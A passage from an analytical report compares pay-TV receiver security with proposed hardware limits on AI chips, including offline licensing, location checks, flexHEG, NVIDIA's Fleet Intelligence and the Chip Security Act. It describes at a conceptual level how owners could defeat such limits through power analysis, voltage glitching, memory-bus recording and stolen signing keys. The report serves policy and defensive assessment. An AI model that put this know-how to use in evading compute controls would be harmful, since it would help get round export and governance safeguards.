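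Security Explorations believes that the 2018 flaw is part of the chip's design and can't be fixed, though manufacturers could make it harder to exploit, for example with an update that stops unauthorised software from reaching the second processor. The key would then be safe only until a pirate found another way to take over the receiver's software, and a receiver that runs a web browser and downloaded applications has many possible points of attack.

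NC+ chose to replace receivers. It told the researchers in February 2018 that the purpose was to improve the security of its signal, as its contracts with content providers required. It would not say how many vulnerable receivers it had replaced. In June, Security Explorations reported that NC+ was still using vulnerable models and offering them to customers, more than six years after ST received the first report. NC+ did not answer the researchers' question about why subscribers had to pay for the replacements when the fault lay with the manufacturers.

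ST's website still listed the STi7111 as in volume production in April 2018. Some of those chips may have contained the fix for the earlier flaws, but a customer could not have known this from the model number.

### Keys that leak through power and radio signals

A chip with none of these software flaws can still lose its pairing key to a side-channel attack. Rambus warned in 2015 that opening a large receiver chip to extract its keys was difficult, but that attackers could often recover them cheaply from outside by measuring the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions.

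The best-known technique is differential power analysis. The attacker records the chip's power use during many decryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and predicts how the readings would vary if the guess were right. With enough recordings, the predictions from the correct guess match the measurements better than those from the others. With AES-128, for example, an attacker can test each of the key's 16 bytes separately, which takes 4,096 guesses (16 × 256) instead of 2<sup>128</sup>.

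A pairing key is a good target for this attack because the receiver uses it often. If the control word changes every ten seconds, the chip performs 8,640 decryptions a day with the same pairing key, and the attacker can record all of them without damaging the receiver. Changing the pairing key more often would limit the number of recordings for each key. Designers can also make the recordings less useful by mixing random values into the calculation.

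Rambus stood to profit from the warning, because it sold CryptoFirewall as the remedy and its Cryptography Research division licensed defences against power analysis. Rambus did not name any receiver chip that pirates had broken in this way, or estimate how many were vulnerable. Power analysis is a well-established method, so an assessor should test for it, but Rambus' account does not show how much piracy it caused.

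The same division ran a certification programme for these defences. In December 2013 the testing company Riscure certified a Broadcom receiver chip under it, according to Advanced Television's *Cryptography, Riscure certify Broadcom STB SoC* (2013). Testing by a separate company is better than testing by the seller, but the seller still set the rules. The certificate also covered only one kind of attack. A chip with ST's flaws could have earned it, because Gowdiak's attack on the pairing needed no power measurements.

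Some laboratories now offer to test both. Keysight's *Streamline Accreditation for Your Chipset Solution* advertises testing receiver chips with hardware and software attacks, and lists Nagra, Irdeto, Verimatrix and Synamedia among the suppliers that have accredited its programmes. It is a sales page and gives no figures on how many chips failed.

### A checklist for assessors

Manufacturers already complete some security checklists themselves, including CI Plus' *Robustness Checklist for ECP Devices* (2018), which covers devices such as plug-in television modules. They answer yes-or-no questions and state whether they have prepared records for an independent expert to review. Those records are more valuable than the answers, because ST's engineers could honestly have answered "yes" if asked whether the main processor was unable to read the keys.

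The checklist below therefore requires evidence that an assessor can examine, given the chip's documentation, a development unit and several production units.

| Question | Evidence to obtain | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Did any test cover attacks that start in software and end in the chip's hardware? | The scope and exclusions of every evaluation, compared side by side | Each laboratory assumed that another had covered it |
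| Which processors and data-moving circuits can reach the keys? | A full list, showing who can change each one's program | The list covers only the main processor |
| What can the chip do with each key? | A table of every command, the keys it accepts and where the result can go | A pairing key works in any command outside the ladder |
| Can software interrupt the chip or change the order of its steps? | Tests of incomplete key loading and of unexpected command sequences | The laboratory tried only the normal sequence |
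| Do the keys stay secret after an attacker takes over all the ordinary software? | A test that begins with administrator rights | The manufacturer relies on nobody gaining those rights |
| Do the units on sale have the same protections as the tested sample? | Fuse settings and debugging ports checked on production units bought at random | The laboratory tested only a unit supplied by the manufacturer |
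| Can power, timing or radio measurements reveal a key? | The number of recordings taken for each key, including the pairing key | The test covered only the root key, or stopped after a few hours |
| What does the score mean? | The full report, with the exact chip version, date, days spent and attacks tried | The supplier provides only a certificate or a level |
| What happens if somebody finds a flaw later? | A tested update process, and a contract stating who pays for replacements | The only remedy is a new receiver, at the customer's expense |
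| Will the manufacturer identify the affected models? | A contractual duty to tell buyers within a fixed time | Confidentiality agreements prevent buyers from finding out |
| Did anyone attack the repaired version afresh? | A new evaluation that looks for other routes to the same keys | The laboratory only repeated the original attack |

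## What a hardware limit on AI chips would have to withstand

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called accelerators, usually known as GPUs. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, but after a sale, enforcement depends mainly on paperwork and inspections. A hardware limit would build part of the rule into the chip, which might stop working, slow down or report the violation if its owner broke the rule.

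Governments could also use such limits to check that companies or other countries are keeping an agreement on AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out the main proposals after a workshop with hardware-security researchers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated how ready each one was. The ratings run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" (needing engineering but no basic research) and "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) to "speculative". They are based on published work, not on tests of chips.

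### What the chip would do

**Hold an expiring licence.** Under offline licensing, an AI chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. Ansari summarises a detailed design by the researcher James Petrie, which would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number, which grants an allowance of computation.
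3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds the allowance to a counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops working properly.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the messages by hand.

The main secret is the authority's private signing key, which never enters the chip. An owner who photographed every circuit would find only the public key, which cannot sign anything. The owner could still try to reset the counter or bypass the check. Petrie therefore proposes repeating the check in thousands of small blocks, each controlling some essential part of the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in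 NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. Ansari points out that these blocks would be exposed across the chip, with no single barrier around them.

The research organisation RAND described a milder version, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari reports that RAND compared it to Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks processor features after payment. Intel On Demand shows that a company can sell chips with locked features, but its customers had much less reason to attack the lock than buyers of restricted AI chips would.

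A chip can prove its rough location by signing a challenge from a trusted server, which measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the round trip was at most 600 kilometres and the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

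Location checks depend on keeping the chip's signing key secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer would answer the checks while the chip ran in another country. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not from one in the nearest Malaysian data centres.

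A chip can attest to its workload by signing a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer fused into it. A developer might use such statements to prove that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, or that a safety test took place, without revealing the model. Chips on sale can already attest to their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Proving what a whole training run did is much harder, because it involves thousands of chips. Confidential computing on the H100, which hides a customer's code and data from the machine's operator, did not initially cover work shared among several GPUs. NVIDIA planned to add this in its next generation.

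Training a large model requires fast links between chips. One proposal would allow those links only within a fixed, approved group and limit traffic with outside chips to less than a gigabyte a second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links. The limit would then depend on the keys that the chips use to identify one another.

New training methods may weaken this limit. Suppose two groups train a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and store each parameter in two bytes. Exchanging the whole model at one gigabyte a second takes 20 seconds. That would severely slow a method that exchanges it every few seconds, but would take up less than 1% of the time of a method that exchanges it once an hour. For a model 100 times larger, each exchange would take 33 minutes. According to Ansari, companies had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters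 over ordinary internet connections, and nobody had published a limit that would stop the largest training runs without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors every instruction and piece of data that enters or leaves the chip. The guarantee processor could measure how much computation the chip does, check licences and sign records of what the chip did. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

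One strong enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but one successful attack on it defeats everything inside. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip. The designers were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought strong physical protection could take several years.

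| Proposal | Secret it relies on | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The authority's signing key, kept outside the chip | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to resist a determined state |
| Location verification | The chip's signing key | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Workload attestation | The chip's signing key | Requires R&D |
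| Approved groups | Keys the chips use to recognise one another | Speculative in the chip; near-term for limits on outside network equipment |
| FlexHEG | Keys inside the guarantee processor | Requires R&D |

Even the proposals that need no new science would take years to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips contained them.

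### What NVIDIA's chips and software already do

The H100 has several of the parts these proposals need. It contains keys stored in fuses, starts only with firmware that has a valid signature, and can sign attestations. It also has counters that record how many calculations it performs. But NVIDIA built the counters to help engineers find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so an owner might be able to falsify the count.

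NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, software that can help locate chips. NVIDIA originally described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server collects readings on temperature, power use and faults, and sends them to NVIDIA.

The program also collects signed measurements of each GPU's firmware and settings. According to NVIDIA, a remote service compares these with the expected values every day, or whenever the customer asks, and reports a pass or a failure. This check, called attestation, works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On Hopper, the H100's generation, the service only monitors the chip.

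NVIDIA's technical description does not explain how the service determines location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, drawing on a Reuters report, says the service measures the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers and is about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address. Wccftech says the result shows which country the chip is in.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a leading developer might use more than 100,000 to train a single model. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying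 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence only reads data and does not limit what a chip can do. NVIDIA told Wccftech that the service contains no kill switch. A smuggler can leave the program off the server, and the GPU will run as usual. But a missing report gives inspectors a reason to visit, and NVIDIA says its own staff will continue to make visits after delivery.

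### The Chip Security Act and related rules

The U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

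In early December the measure was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made few changes, though the final text was not yet public.

The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. The rule could rely on location checks by trusted servers, periodic audits, or statements from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, so an exporter might comply without adding anything to the chip.

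The text also states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (disabling chips outside a permitted area) or physical hardware changes to verify location. It exempts chips inside the United States. If Congress passes this wording, the Act will not by itself bring about offline licensing, approved groups or flexHEG.

Within two years, the department would have to assess possible stronger measures, including what it would cost to tamper with chips on a large scale. It could then take another two years to require any of them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from an earlier version of the Act that such measures might not arrive until about four years after it passes. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before an inspector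 arrived. The June version uses the same word, so the objection still applies.

The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). They aim to stop restricted customers from renting chips in other countries. A location check cannot detect these rentals because the chips never move. The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

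The other is still only a plan. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, intends to propose a law under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives no further details, but his proposal would be much closer to offline licensing than anything in the current bill.

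### An attacker with no customers

TV pirates had to sell their cards, so the operator could buy one, take it apart, identify the stolen keys and sue the seller. A government or large company that removed the limits from its own AI chips would have no reason to tell anyone, so the licensing authority might never see an unlocked chip or learn how the attack worked.

Such an attacker could also spend far more than pay-TV pirates did. The pirate Chris Cary paid $105,000 to have a Sky card reverse engineered. AI chip smuggling already involves much larger sums. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an American senator's office cited reports of at least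 eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

The attacker would own many chips and could destroy some while learning how they work. O'Gara and colleagues say that protections may have to resist attackers up to and including states, whether or not they open the chip.

A TV pirate could serve thousands of customers with one stolen key because they all needed the same control word. But copying a key from an AI chip adds no computing power, so an attacker has to remove the limit from each chip they want to use. The cost of doing this to each chip therefore matters as well as the cost of working out the method.

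Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 more than a locked one and developing an attack costs $20 million. The table shows how the attacker's profit depends on the cost of applying the attack to each chip.

| Cost to free each chip | Chips needed to break even | Profit from 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 669 | $279 million |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $180 million |
| $25,000 | 4,000 | $30 million |
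| $30,000 | Never breaks even | A loss of $20 million |

Doubling the development cost to $40 million would reduce each profit by only $20 million, whereas raising the cost per chip from $100 to $10,000 would reduce it by $99 million. A software attack that works on every chip is therefore the greatest danger, while an attack that requires a skilled technician to open each package may not be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, and a state that could not buy computing power elsewhere might pay much more than $30,000 to unlock a chip.

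Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Ansari notes that electricity records and infrared images can help reveal undeclared data centres, though power use alone cannot show that one is training AI. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows inspectors whether someone has tampered with it, and does not insist on hardware that nobody can open. International nuclear inspectors similarly look for signs of diversion. This approach is reasonable for an owner who has agreed to inspections, but it would do little about smuggled chips, which inspectors would have to find first.

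### What physical access exposes

Several of the proposals depend on a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area that many newer cardless receivers use. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, and its security record is mixed. Ansari lists attacks on Intel's SGX, an early version for server processors. One of them, Plundervolt, used software to lower the processor's voltage until it made mistakes, much as Gerlinsky did with workbench equipment.

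An owner with physical access can also record the data passing between a processor and its memory. Server processors keep most of their data in separate memory chips and encrypt it before sending it over the connecting wires, called the memory bus. But to save time, many always encrypt the same contents at the same memory address in the same way. The owner can then see when values repeat and may be able to work out secrets from the pattern. Repeated packets allowed attackers to recover DVB's scrambling keys for a similar reason.

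In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that recording a server's memory traffic is a practical way to extract its secret keys. Their attack, TEE.fail, used a device built from equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic on a modern server's memory bus. They recovered keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, including a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With that key, an owner could make an unprotected machine look protected. They also showed how to undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, which relies partly on the server's processor.

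Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will prevent this kind of physical attack. That is defensible for a cloud service, where customers mainly fear intruders and dishonest administrators who work remotely. But a limit meant to restrain the machine's owner would have to withstand such attacks.

The attack affects some proposals more than others. An accelerator's own memory sits in the same package as its processor, so there is no exposed socket where someone could insert a recorder. A licence check carried out entirely inside the accelerator would not depend on the server's memory. TEE.fail is therefore strong evidence against trusting attestations from a server whose owner may be hostile, but it does not show that anyone can extract the fused key from an AI chip.

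### Objections from chipmakers and buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster replied that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

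NVIDIA has since weakened the association's argument by requiring some customers to use a location tool. But three days after that announcement, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the size of the supply chain made it difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where chips end up, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that computers containing NVIDIA's chips were reaching China illegally. Huang's statement about tracking is compatible with the new requirement if the tool can locate only the chips of customers who run it. How well such tools would resist an owner who wanted to deceive them also remains untested.

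Buyers have a different worry about licences, because whoever issues them can disable a country's data centres by refusing to renew. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. Petrie and his colleagues suggested requiring approval from most or all of an agreed group of governments, so that no single government could cut off a rival. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Longer licences would also give buyers more protection from a sudden dispute, but a one-year licence would let a smuggled chip run for a year.

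A thief with the licensing authority's signing key could license every chip that accepts it, and an attacker who stopped the authority from issuing licences could eventually shut down all of those chips. Offline licensing carries this danger because it has to be able to stop or slow a chip in order to work. Supporters can answer that location checks don't need that power. The June version of the Act also tells the Commerce Department to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms, though this would not remove the danger from offline licensing.

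Some critics expect buyers to turn to chips from other countries. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall column by a former congressman, notes that Congress put strict export controls on American satellites in 1998 and that foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts. It also reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is relevant, but the Huawei figure is weak evidence about location checks because the United States was already restricting sales to China for other reasons.

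O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable checks could instead increase sales by giving governments less reason to extend export controls to more countries. The June text calls for the Commerce Department to consider relaxing export controls, and allows it to waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had passed their background checks now faced another time-consuming layer of compliance. He said he did not yet know whether it would slow business, but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help those customers get approval.

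## Which pay-TV design features carry over to AI chips

Licence checks for AI chips resemble digital rights management (DRM), which companies use to control access to films, games and software. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, calls the two conceptually very similar. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares a chip's operating licence to the product licence that unlocks a piece of software.

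Rohlf warns against being reassured by security hardware that has survived in other products. The security circuit in Apple's iPhone has largely held up, but he expects attackers to spend far more on unlocking export-controlled AI chips than on unlocking phones. The same caution applies to VideoGuard's record. Rohlf and CNAS compare AI chips with DRM or software licences in general. The more specific parallels with pay TV below are this report's own analysis, except where a source is cited.

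### A key the device needs, or a check it has to pass

A pay-TV receiver needs the control word to unscramble the picture, so a pirate who rewrites its software or bypasses its circuits still needs that key. An AI chip doesn't use the licence in its calculations, because it already has the arithmetic circuits and its owner supplies the data. The chip only checks whether the licence is valid, so an attacker who can make the rest of the chip act as if the check had passed no longer needs a licence.

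The closest pay-TV precedent is DirecTV's H card, which pirates defeated by changing its list of channels without altering its cryptography. The secret custom circuits that made cards hard to clone would also do little to protect a licence check on an AI chip. Pirates had to reproduce the circuits' hidden calculation to clone a card, but the owner of an AI chip already has the genuine circuits and only wants them to keep working.

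*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) describes an off-switch that repeats the check in thousands of small blocks. Each block might control a simple job, such as sending a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If an attacker disabled only a few blocks, the chip would still give wrong answers. Designers would place the transistors for the check beside those for the job, so that cutting out the check would risk damaging the circuit that does the job. The most common type of ion beam is also too coarse to reliably edit the circuits of the most advanced chips.

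Suppose a voltage disturbance has a 99.9% chance of making any one of a chip's 10,000 blocks accept a false licence. If the blocks fail independently, the chance that all of them accept it at once is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. But identical blocks may all fail together, in which case 10,000 checks give no more protection than one. Petrie therefore recommends randomising when each block runs its check and putting several different designs on the same chip.

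He also considers an attacker who rewrites a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Designers would have to search the layout for ways to do this. The proposed design has not been built, so nobody knows how independent the blocks would be in practice.

### Encrypting something the chip needs

A designer could make the licence more like a control word by encrypting something the chip needs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers encrypting the chip's firmware under a key derived from electrical measurements of its protective enclosure. Cutting the enclosure would change the measurements and destroy the key. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker would need only one decrypted copy of the firmware to unlock every device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

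Changing the firmware often would not solve this. An old control word becomes useless because the broadcaster has scrambled the next few seconds with a different one. A chip's circuits stay the same, so last year's firmware would still work unless the chip checked for old versions and refused to load them, which gives an attacker another check to bypass. Petrie and Aarne also mention encrypting the settings that tune the accelerator. If these settings differed enough from chip to chip, one leaked set would not work on other chips, but an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could calculate new ones.

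Encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is closer to what pay TV does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting them so that only specific devices can decrypt them. Without the key, the weights are as useless as a scrambled film, even to someone who bypasses a licence check. But this protects only the encrypted model. A chip's owner does not need the key to train a new model or to download one that its developer has published.

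Encrypted weights also bring back the problem of a shared secret, because someone who extracted the decrypted weights from one approved chip could run the model on any suitable hardware and give copies to others. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard disk, and the copy would keep working, unlike a pay-TV key that expires after ten seconds. Encryption helps protect a model from theft but does little to limit how much computing a chip's owner can do.

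### Binding a licence to one chip or cluster

The counterpart of pairing is a licence that works in only one chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version of offline licensing that some existing chips could support after a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, the licence number and an allowance, such as 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, that would last about 7.7 days.

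The chip rejects a licence issued for another chip, so an owner cannot use the same licence in thousands of chips. The random numbers in the off-switch design have the same effect.

Individual licences are easier to deliver than individual control words. Broadcasters lacked the bandwidth to send every receiver its own message every few seconds, but a licensing authority sends far fewer messages. If each of 10,000 chips had 1,000 blocks, and each block needed a new licence every 30 days, the authority would have to sign ten million licences every 30 days, or about four a second.

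However, the protection is weaker than strong pairing, where a receiver without the pairing key cannot decrypt the card's output. An AI licence can still be read by a chip other than the one it was issued for, and the only protection is that the chip rejects it. In the firmware design, an attacker who could change the chips' identity numbers could use one licence in all of them.

A designer could also make the chip work only in a particular server. This would stop thieves from selling chips separately, but not smugglers who moved the whole server. Pairing a pay-TV card with one receiver had the same limit, because it could not stop ViewTech from selling complete receivers.

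Tying chips to an approved cluster makes more direct use of encryption. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that uses the guarantee processor in each flexHEG device:

1. The cluster's operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission and receives the public keys of the approved devices.
3. The processor creates a random session key, encrypts it under those public keys and sends it to the approved devices.
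4. The sender encrypts its data with the session key, and the approved devices decrypt it.

An unapproved chip would receive only encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. They also point out that an attacker who broke into one approved device could use its stored session keys to read or fake other devices' messages. If attackers modified the devices at both ends of a link, those devices could exchange unencrypted data, so the key is necessary only while at least one end enforces encryption.

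Cluster operators would face the same inconvenience as a subscriber with a broken receiver, because each replacement chip would need approval before it could join the cluster. If 5% of chips failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about ten replacements a week.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

An AI chip may need secrets to sign attestations, prove its location, encrypt its links and decrypt models. A key ladder offers a way to organise them. The manufacturer puts a different secret in each chip, and the chip derives a separate key from it for each job. If S is the chip's secret and h is a hash function, two of the keys could be:

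- Link key = h(S ‖ "links")
- Model key = h(S ‖ "models")

If an AI chip used the same key to decrypt models and data from neighbouring chips, its owner could feed it an encrypted model disguised as a neighbour's data. The chip would decrypt the model and might let the owner's software read it. STMicroelectronics' receiver chips had flaws partly because they accepted a pairing key in too many commands.

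The chip could also derive a separate set of keys for each government or company, as ETSI's ladder does for each operator.

None of this strengthens the licence check in Petrie's main off-switch design, because the chip holds no secret for a ladder to protect. But Petrie also proposes including some blocks that rely on secrets, in case quantum computers break today's public-key methods. In one version, each block shares a 256-bit key with the authority. The authority would have to keep a list of these keys, much as the licensing authority does in ETSI's older ladder, and anyone who stole the list could write licences that those blocks would accept.

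Another version uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain 50 that the block selects at random, so every licence reveals part of the secret. After 100 licences, an attacker might have seen half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations would take about a year. Petrie expects 100 licences to last roughly five years if the authority renews them monthly and the chip rarely restarts.

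### Expiry in place of new keys

A licensing authority can cut off a chip by withholding its next licence, just as a broadcaster can cut off a viewer by withholding the next key, and neither has to reach the device. Petrie chose expiring licences because an owner can keep a chip offline, where no message telling it to switch off will reach it. The approach carries over well, except that an expired control word is useless whatever the receiver does, while an expired licence stops a chip only if the chip keeps an accurate count.

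The chip also has to record which licences it has used, or the owner could load the same one again. In the firmware design, it could do this with fuses that nobody can reset, but Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last more than eight years with monthly renewals but less than two with weekly ones. Frequent renewals would use up the chip's permanent memory, whereas frequent changes in pay TV took bandwidth.

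The firmware design counts clock cycles, so a licence lasts twice as long on a chip that runs half the time. An owner could also stockpile licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

In both of his designs, any unused allowance is wiped when the chip loses power. A smuggled chip might therefore arrive with no allowance left. With the firmware design, however, a smuggler who had saved a licence could use it to restart the chip. Honest owners would also need another licence after every power cut.

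### Keeping the check on the same silicon

Cardless receivers put the keys and the descrambler in one chip, so there was no exposed connection between card and receiver. Petrie and Aarne see the same advantage in putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip, where attackers would find it much harder to alter the signals. A separate component would be easier to disconnect, and someone could divert AI chips before the manufacturer fitted it. The TEE.fail attack, which recovered keys by recording a server's memory traffic, supports their reasoning.

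The disadvantage is again the time it would take. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development until chips without the hardware stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. Frontier developers, though, replace their chips faster than households replace receivers. A manufacturer that found a weakness could fix it in the next generation, but the old chips would keep working.

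The comparison with pay TV is less helpful for limits that cover a whole training run. A receiver chip handles all the decryption for its own screen, while an accelerator does only a small part of the training. Petrie and Aarne observe that each accelerator, on its own, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The chips would have to exchange trustworthy records before any of them could detect that the run had exceeded a limit.

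### Firmware updates in place of new cards

The nearest equivalent of posting new cards is a firmware update that the owner cannot reverse. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept in a counter that can only increase. Suppose version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7. If the owner installs version 8 and the stored minimum rises to 8, the chip will never accept version 7 again. But a chip whose minimum is still 6 will accept version 7, because the manufacturer signed it. Petrie warns that the owner of such a chip could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

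An authority could make updates a condition of using the chip. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless it has up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could, for example, require an update every three months. The update and licence requirements would work only on owners who had not found a way past the module.

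Issuing new smart cards was more effective because the operator could also change the broadcast, as BSkyB did when it stopped every clone in 1994. An AI chip that someone has already unlocked does not depend on anything the authority sends, so it would keep running. Rohlf also says that these hardware limits will be harder to patch than ordinary software because the adversary has the device.

An attacker may also bypass the signature check itself. Petrie and Aarne describe replacing the firmware and disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may load the unauthorised firmware, much as DigiCipher 2's chip ran Gerlinsky's program.

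Updates also can't change what is built into the hardware. In the off-switch design, the authority can't replace the public key in the circuits if someone steals the matching signing key. Ansari similarly notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner needs new hardware.

Designers could put some of the security in a replaceable part, as pay-TV companies did with cards. Petrie and Aarne discuss a standard plug-in module for managing servers, which a data centre can replace without changing the main circuit board. But the module is not on the main path for data, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A hostile data-centre owner would also have no reason to install a stronger module unless the chips required it, whereas a subscriber had to install a new card to keep watching television.

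### How far one break spreads

A key extracted from an AI chip unlocks only that chip, because copying the key adds no computing power. Old equipment is also less dangerous than in pay TV, where an old receiver could leak control words to everyone. An old AI chip without a limit provides only its own computing power.

Rohlf argues that the limit offers no protection unless every GPU powerful enough to be covered by the export controls has it, because an adversary will use the ones that don't. This is a serious problem if unrestricted chips are plentiful, but a few thousand of them cannot replace hundreds of thousands of restricted ones.

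A single attack can still free many chips, either by exploiting a flaw they all share (a class break), which Rohlf expects to be very cheap if the flaw is in software, or by stealing the key that signs licences.

### An example with 10,000 chips

Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use on a scale of 10,000 chips or more, so this example uses that number. The figures are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

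- All 10,000 chips run continuously.
- Each licence lasts 30 days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over that period.
- A chip keeps its unused allowance when someone moves it, unlike in Petrie's designs.
- The authority detects a diversion immediately and stops renewing the licences of the missing chips.
- Each chip shares a different secret with the authority, which an attacker could use to write licences for that chip.
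- Every chip also accepts licences signed with one common key.

A chip-day is one chip running for one day.

| What happens | Chips affected | Unauthorised use in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker extracts one chip's key | 1 | 365 chip-days |
| Smugglers divert chips without breaking the limit | 1,000 | 15,000 chip-days |
| Someone finds a flaw that software can exploit on every chip | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3.65 million chip-days |
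| A thief steals the common signing key | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3.65 million chip-days |

An attacker who extracts one chip's key can write new licences for that chip, so expiry no longer limits it, but the other 9,999 chips remain locked. If a laboratory needed two days to extract each key, it could unlock about 180 chips in a year, less than 2% of the 10,000.
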